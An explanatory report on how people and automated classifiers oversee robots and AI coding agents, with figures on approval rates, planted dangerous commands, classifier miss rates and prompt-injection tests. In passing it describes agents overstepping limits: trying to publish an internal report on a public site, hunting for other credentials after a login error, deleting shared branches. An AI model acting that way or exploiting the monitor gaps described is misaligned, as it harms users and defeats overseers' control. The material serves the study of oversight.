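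*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) proposes a new model of fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, that separates the time a robot can run by itself from the time its user thinks it can. In a validation study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. The robot's abilities set the upper limit, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the user's estimate becomes less accurate. This makes sense because a user who trusts the robot too much comes back late, while one who trusts it too little wastes time on checks.

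Supervision is also harder when an operator returning to a task needs a long time to reconstruct its state. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person with many robots has to remember what each one is doing and what it can do, and that this memory is limited, so each additional robot makes interacting with all the others harder. Cummings and Mitchell thought the effort of switching between machines deserved more attention but couldn't measure it, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone, not when the operator had understood its situation.

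### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis avoid some of these problems because they request help automatically and their remote staff don't have to prevent collisions. One person can therefore support far more vehicles than a drone operator can. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

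That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but Waymo treats the actual working ratio as confidential. Some of the fleet is presumably off the road at any given moment, which would lower the figure. Some of the 70 agents belong to a team that handles collisions and emergency services, so fewer people answer routine requests.

Waymo uses a shared pool of agents rather than assigning each agent particular cars to watch. When a car's software hasn't resolved a situation, it sends a request to the pool. An agent might suggest a path around an obstacle and then return to the pool, typically within seconds. The car usually resolves the situation before an answer arrives. Pooling keeps queues short because a request has to wait only when every qualified agent is busy. However, the agent hasn't been watching the car and must make sense of the scene from scratch.

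The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how often the cars can need a person. If all 3,000 are in service and each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents working without a pause could answer one request per car about every 21 minutes. Nobody outside the companies knows the true rate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Several of the companies say the figures are commercially confidential. Missy Cummings, co-author of the drone study, has suggested that disclosure would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

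The seven companies did describe what their remote staff may do, and most limit them to advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's staff can't drive its trucks, and that if nobody answers, a truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had never used it outside training. Tesla told the senator in its letter that, as a last resort, its staff may take direct control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped, and drive it at up to 10 mph. While a staff member is driving, the car's neglect time is zero and that person's fan-out is 1.

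Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they have too much to do, it can bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available to passengers. These measures are a sensible response to the 70% finding, although they can't do much for cars that are already stuck when a whole district loses power.

A remote agent can answer quickly and still be wrong. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All the companies had said their cars would reject dangerous advice. The senator's report doesn't establish whether the agent was busy or rushed, so the case isn't evidence that Waymo's agents supervise too many cars. But it shows that the fan-out formula can count an intervention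 as finished even when it leaves the car doing something unsafe.

### Several coding agents at once

Software developers have started to supervise AI agents in a similar way, and some say they run three to eight at a time. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes interviews and other early research with 14 developers who regularly do this. The developers had to coordinate the agents as well as monitor them, and they lost time switching between sessions and working out how far each agent had got.

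Published neglect and interaction times for coding agents are hard to find, so every time in this table is an assumption:

| | Works alone | Answer or review | Re-orientation | Fan-out without re-orientation | Fan-out with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks permission for single commands | 2 min | 20 s | 40 s | 7 | 3 |
| Agent returns with a finished change | 15 min | 5 min | 3 min | 4 | 2.9 |
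| Agent returns with a change four times as large | 60 min | 20 min | 3 min | 4 | 3.6 |

Answering a permission prompt takes only seconds, but if the developer needs twice as long to recall what the agent was doing, they can supervise fewer than half as many agents as the answering time alone would allow. With longer tasks, the developer has to re-orient less often for the same amount of work. Longer tasks don't raise the ceiling of four, though, because an agent that works four times as long also produces four times as much to review. A more capable agent would raise it only if the developer could review each piece of work faster, perhaps because automatic tests had already caught most of the errors.

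Unlike a drone circling over a threat, a coding agent can usually wait for an answer without doing harm. But the developer is tempted to clear the queue by reading less. With no re-orientation time, cutting the five-minute review in the table to 30 seconds raises the fan-out from 4 to 31. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the review, and reviewers may become less reliable as the queue grows.

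The assumption of independence also fails when agents work on the same code. One agent's change can invalidate what another is building, and both then need the developer at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures in systems of interacting agents, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

Better tools may make switching between sessions easier. ParallelPilot is one such tool, with a planning interface, a log of what each agent has done and a dashboard that shows which sessions need attention and summarises them. Participants reported that they could resume a session more easily and comfortably supervise more sessions. But feeling comfortable is weak evidence of supervising well, and the drone operators with the most helpful-looking display controlled their aircraft poorly.

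Olsen and Goodrich suggest testing this more directly by adding machines until the team's results stop improving. A developer could do the same with coding agents, adding one at a time and counting only the changes that still work a few weeks later.

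## What people catch when they approve AI agents' actions

A developer with several coding agents waiting for approval can get through the requests faster by reading less of each one. The number of dangerous actions this lets through depends on how often the requests are dangerous and how many of the dangerous ones people would have caught by reading them.

### What a prompt shows and what a click permits

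Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could allow the action, refuse it or click "don't ask again". But as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, such prompts show commands rather than their effects on the user's files. Each of these commands looks routine:

| Command in the prompt | What it does | What the user would have to know |
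|---|---|---|
| `python3 setup.py` | Runs a program stored in a file | Everything the file contains |
| `git reset --hard` | Returns the project to an earlier recorded version | Whether there is unrecorded work to lose |
| `git push` | Uploads code to a shared store | Whether the store is public, and whether the code contains secrets |

The user also has to judge whether the action is what they asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The user has an advantage over any other reviewer here because they know which branches they meant, and nobody else can tell that from the command.

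A click can also permit much more than the command on the screen. A standing rule that allows any Python command lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow almost as much. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share with almost unlimited permissions was between about a quarter and a half. 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

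*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt hadn't given the user enough information. Some reports involved both.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through reflexively. But an approval rate, like the override rate for drug alerts, depends on the requests as well as on the reviewer:

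approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − r) + d(1 − h)

Here d is the share of requests that deserve refusal, h is the share of those that the user refuses, and r is the share of sound requests that the user refuses. Suppose 30 requests in every 1,000 deserve refusal:

| | Bad requests refused | Bad requests approved | Sound requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 30 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
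| Someone who refuses 3% at random | 1 | 29 | 29 | 97% |

Dangerous requests may make up much less than 3% of all requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI model classified nearly a million actions by agents on the company's public interface for developers and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. If so few requests are dangerous, users could miss every one and still refuse 3% of requests for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach.

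The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or newer users may have given it easier work. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

### One dangerous command per session

To measure what people catch, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

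The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
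| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 it missed, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People also seem to have found those 116 harder to catch, refusing 5% of them compared with 15% of the commands the classifier blocked.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with habituation, but it accounts for little of the overall failure, because even at the early rate testers would have approved five out of six dangerous commands. Most of them evidently weren't checking closely from the start, didn't recognise the danger, or didn't think it mattered in a test.

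The decline has several possible causes. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity, d′. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on and 0.5% later. With hit rates of 17% and 5%, d′ would be about 0.93 in both periods, which would mean that testers had become more reluctant to refuse anything but no worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already dealt with 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful to begin with.

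Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment while announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default. The planted commands were also the kind the classifier is designed to block. Its 89% block rate would mean little if it blocked harmless commands as often, although Anthropic had earlier measured that error rate at 0.4% on its employees' work.

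The testers were probably less careful than developers guarding their own work, because they had no files to lose and may have wanted to finish the job, like many participants in the laboratory study of browser warnings. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a developer working on a live customer database. It is better evidence that an approval step can fail badly when people click through a long series of routine requests.

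*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment by Yan that supports this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. When they could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them, which led back to the approval step where they made these mistakes.

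### What developers say about their own approvals

Salerno and colleagues also surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, an average approval rate understates the care people take with the most dangerous requests.

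Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four per cent often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Sixty-one per cent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, so a developer may read every line of a new feature without learning that the agent sent a password to an outside server while writing it.

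Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to examine requests less. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent the whole profession.

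Approving some requests without a proper check may be a reasonable use of time. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who checks every request spends more than eight hours, on average, for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile to protect a company's database, but not a scratch file.

### Finished work that looks right

Users also have to decide whether to accept an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who had at least basic skill in Python. Each had a coding agent write six short functions. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their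 own examples and question the agent.

They resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the work, but not in a way that would expose the fault. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have revealed this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got:

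| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

They resolved two more faults without going through all these stages. The largest drop came between the first two stages, when people checked the code without working out what might be wrong with it. Some asked the agent to check its own work. A reminder to be careful probably wouldn't have helped them much, because they needed to know what to test. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

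A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The paper's overall rates also imply one more catch after a visible failure than these two counts include. If that catch belongs to the smaller group, the second figure becomes 2 of 11 and the contrast is weaker.

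These participants caught a larger share of subtle faults than Anthropic's testers did of obvious dangers. One likely reason is that a third of their tasks contained a silent fault and another third a visible one, so they had grounds to expect trouble. They also spent minutes on each task. But the people and the tasks differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

### Watching instead of approving

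Experienced users rely less on approving each step. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

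Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them and stepping in when necessary. The data fit that interpretation but don't show that users step in at the right moments. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the agent enough to keep using it.

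Many interruptions are unrelated to danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic didn't measure how many turns needed a correction, so it can't say what share of errors users caught.

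People who watch an agent closely can still miss things, because they tend to look where it is working. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that click and type on websites containing dark patterns, which are manipulative designs such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants did some tasks alone and in others supervised an agent that they could stop or override. Agents avoided these designs better with oversight, but participants said they hadn't noticed the manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

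The difference of seven percentage points is small and depends on what people said afterwards. Participants also had to divide their attention between the web page and a panel describing the agent's plan, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A better display might therefore reduce the problem.

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), twenty people booked holiday rentals or shopped through an agent that a researcher secretly operated, in tasks that included errors and high risks. The purpose was to learn what users want from such agents, but researchers could get firmer evidence by using the same set-up to count how many planted errors people stop in time.

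### Which mechanisms are at work

Some of the problems that researchers found in cockpits, cars and hospitals appear clearly in these studies, while for others the evidence is thin:

| Mechanism | Evidence from people supervising AI agents |
|---|---|
| Worse detection over a long series | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later on. Habituation, tiredness and a stricter criterion could each explain it. |
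| Automation bias | Demonstrated in the Python tasks. Some people accepted code because the checks passed, although they could have tested it further. |
| Complacency | Suggested by developers who approve without close review. To confirm it, researchers would need to know how often requests are dangerous and how much harm they would do. |
| Low-prevalence effect | Suggested by the low catch rate for a single planted command. Neither experiment varied how often dangers appeared. |
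| Reduced situation awareness | Suggested by the accounts of people watching an agent use websites. |
| Mode confusion and skill loss | Not tested. The beginners' poor results show the value of skill, not that anyone had lost it. |

### Where an approval differs from a takeover

An agent that asks permission waits for an answer, so a developer can read the script or ask a colleague before replying. The driver in Anhui had about four seconds between the warning and the barrier. Refusing is also usually safe because the agent doesn't act, whereas a car can't stop on a motorway without creating a new danger. Slow reactions therefore can't explain why testers approved 910 dangerous commands.

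People seem to do better when they use the time they have. In the Python tasks, they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent faults that they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't, although some of the extra time went into making the repair. With permission prompts, the pressure to hurry comes mostly from the user's wish to get on with the work. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

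Approving an agent's action can also be harder than taking over a car because a mistake may take longer to notice. A driver who steers badly sees and feels the car drift and may have time to correct it, but a user who approves a bad command may see nothing unusual until the damage is done. By then the agent may have taken many more steps.

When users let the agent run without approval, they have to notice a bad action, understand it and interrupt before it finishes. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a deletion within it can take less than a second. Experienced users let the agent run this way in more than 40% of their sessions, where they face much the same time pressure as a driver taking over, often without a warning that anything is wrong.

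## Alternatives to approving every agent action

A user can keep an agent in check without approving every action. The agent can ask less often, or ask once about a whole plan. A second AI system can review its actions. The user can also steer the work in progress, and an employer can change the conditions in which people review it. All of these save attention, but each makes safety depend on something new, such as which questions the agent asks, the plan or the reviewing software.

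### Asking less often

If people get worse at reviewing as requests accumulate, an unnecessary question has a cost, because it uses attention that a dangerous request may need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built this idea into a simulation. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance that they catch a dangerous action, and it depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

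r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews done and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can do before they begin to tire. With a capacity of 25, reliability is perfect up to the 25th review, 0.5 at the 50th and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 agent actions, labelling 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. An AI model scored each action for risk, and the system asked the reviewer only about those above a certain score. Lowering that score meant asking about more actions:

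| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the system was safer when it asked for approval of about 64% of actions than when it asked for approval of all of them, even though it allowed some dangerous actions without asking.

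The simulation had no human reviewers. Its result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan states, so it shows what would happen if people tired in this way, not that they do. The order of the actions also affects the result. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly, the formula would give about 52% for asking about everything, not 57%. The simulated reviewer also never recovers. Five people with a capacity of 25, each reviewing 25 of the actions, would catch every dangerous one, so the model supports adding reviewers or rest breaks as much as asking fewer questions.

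The model's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If ordinary users are like them, they would still approve most dangerous requests even without fatigue. The model also leaves out the possibility that people might take each request more seriously if they saw fewer of them.

Asking less often also requires a good way to choose which actions to ask about. Turan's risk scorer could catch every dangerous action only by asking about nearly every safe one too. Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most relaxed one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan had chosen mostly hard cases, so ordinary commands would be easier to sort.

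### Reviewing plans

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, and Anthropic suggests that they scrutinise plans more. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, which could explain the whole gap. Suppose that a plan contains 16 decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is:

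1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39

The number of decisions is invented to fit, but the example shows how little can be learned about attention from the two rates. Many rejections may also reflect taste, as when a developer prefers a different library or a smaller change. These rejections are still useful because changing course takes little effort before the work begins. Researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans to find out whether users would notice them, as Anthropic did with single commands.

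Users also need to know whether a plan predicts what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. Two incidents inside Anthropic show why this is risky. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, the agent got a login error and started searching for other credentials. A plan probably wouldn't have mentioned either step, because each was a response to an obstacle that came up during the work.

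One remedy is to require the agent to ask before doing anything outside the plan. Software then has to determine whether an action falls within a plan written in ordinary language, and automated review involves much the same problem.

### Letting software review the actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, software takes over most of the approvals. Actions that only read files go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. The AI classifier mentioned earlier checks most of the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

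| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from actions agents actually attempted, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

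Like a hospital alarm, a classifier can be wrong most of the times it goes off if real dangers are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, but also about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be right. A nurse might learn to ignore such an alarm, but fatigue and repetition don't affect the classifier, and after a wrong block the agent usually only has to try again.

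In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A human reviewer should be better at judging whether the user agreed, but Anthropic's experiment with testers hardly measured this, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

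This comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each step by hand when working on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

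The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the safety systems hypothetically flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate, reversing the order.

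Outside organisations ran two further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that these figures don't measure the miss rate on real work. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

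Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, later versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode regardless of plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms this as of November, with exceptions such as sessions run from scripts. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This prompt resembles a Level 3 takeover request more than a routine permission prompt, because it signals that something may be wrong. It may also reach a user who hasn't followed the agent's work for hours.

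The developer Simon Willison, who blogs about AI tools, agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval. But he pointed out that the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This approach follows Bainbridge's advice for fast failures, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

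Anthropic describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the wider network breaks the isolation. It also says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. A sensible approach would be to restrict access where the task allows it, use the classifier for routine work and keep human review for the few actions that could do great damage. People would then review fewer requests, although nobody has shown that they would review them well.

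### Working alongside the agent

Instead of only accepting or rejecting, users can help to plan the work and take turns with the agent at the steps.

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for web tasks, lets the user edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used it to run three tasks at once. Person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. Ten of those errors came from 12 attempts at one question, about how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, when the basket held two.

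The participants could steer the agent, but they first had to notice that something needed changing. The log recorded every step, and many participants found it too long and repetitive to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then had another 12 people judge finished answers using three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required and how the agent had met each requirement. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

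A third study, again with 12 people, tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The differences from the original display, in standard deviations, were:

| | New interface compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 0.65 shorter |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 higher, not a meaningful difference |
| Confidence in the agent's answer when people missed an error | 0.85 higher |

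The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The higher confidence is still concerning, because a clear summary can reassure people about a wrong answer as easily as a right one. A designer who measured only speed and satisfaction would have judged the new interface a success.

The evidence on joint planning is no more encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. In other studies they mention, however, people working with an agent did better than the agent alone.

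Steering an agent during a run lets people express preferences that they might not think of when reviewing a plan. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each did 20 web tasks with an agent that they could pause or override. They stepped in to correct errors, to deal with menus and pages that the agent could not handle, and to state preferences, some of which occurred to them only as they watched. Even an agent that made no errors would need this last kind of correction, because someone buying toothpaste, for example, might not think to name a brand until the agent picks one they don't want.

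Some participants almost never intervened, and others did so often. A third group stepped in early and briefly, then handed control back. A fourth group waited until late in the task and finished it themselves. This pattern is closest to a traditional takeover.

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would step in, then built an agent that asked the user only at those moments. Sixteen people used it, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for an earlier agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, so the comparison was mostly between different people. The ratings covered things like effort and sense of control, but not safety.

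The predictions were also weak. The best model classified 85.3% of steps correctly, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention, although it did identify some interventions. A more basic problem is that the models learned to predict when people intervene rather than when they should. If users habitually overlook a kind of danger, an agent trained on their behaviour will learn not to ask about it.

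### Supporting the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat the needs of the overseer as being as important as the agent's abilities. They want developers to change the software and employers to change the job, because a better display can't help someone who is exhausted or who lacks the knowledge to judge the work. These are some of their proposals, with a difficulty that each would face in practice:

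| Proposal | How it works | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | The reviewer records their own answer before seeing the agent's | Nobody can do this for hundreds of commands |
| Review in batches | The agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | It comes too late for an irreversible step within the batch |
| Track review times | The employer looks for approvals that get faster when the work gets no simpler | Reviewers may learn to wait before they click |
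| Plant known errors | Missed errors lead to a break, a change of task or retraining | As in airport screening, they must resemble real ones |
| Separate the roles | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval | A developer working alone has to do both |

Committing to a judgment before seeing the agent's output looks more promising for reviewing finished work than for approving single commands. In the Python tasks described earlier, people most often failed because they hadn't worked out what might be wrong with the code. A developer who wrote down the risks and a few tests before opening the agent's solution might avoid this, although those experiments didn't try it.

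Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified accounts that are easy to approve. They don't show that this has happened to any agent, but the possibility gives developers a reason to check approvals against an independent measure of correctness before training on them.

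They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of AI and automation. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could also use the tracking data to judge performance, which might encourage reviewers to merely look careful.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a long plan is under way. The objection has some support, since experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agents more often than newcomers, but nobody has shown that experienced users catch more errors.

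Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because people rarely study such material closely and it can increase unwarranted trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, found higher confidence in wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues don't expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary either, because current safety rules require oversight and some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs.

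### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put some of these needs into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, education and credit scoring. Their providers must design them so that overseers can do the following, in proportion to the circumstances:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
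- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The list doesn't require a person to approve each action. An agent with an automated reviewer could presumably comply if a person could follow its work and stop it, while an agent that constantly asked for approval might not comply if its prompts included too little information for the overseer to interpret what it was doing.

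Knowing about automation bias may achieve little by itself. Similarly, knowing about agents' security problems didn't seem to make developers more careful in Wu and colleagues' survey. Mitchell and colleagues criticize oversight rules more broadly, because the rules specify what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

Acting by itself doesn't make an AI agent high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 won't cover most everyday use of coding agents. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
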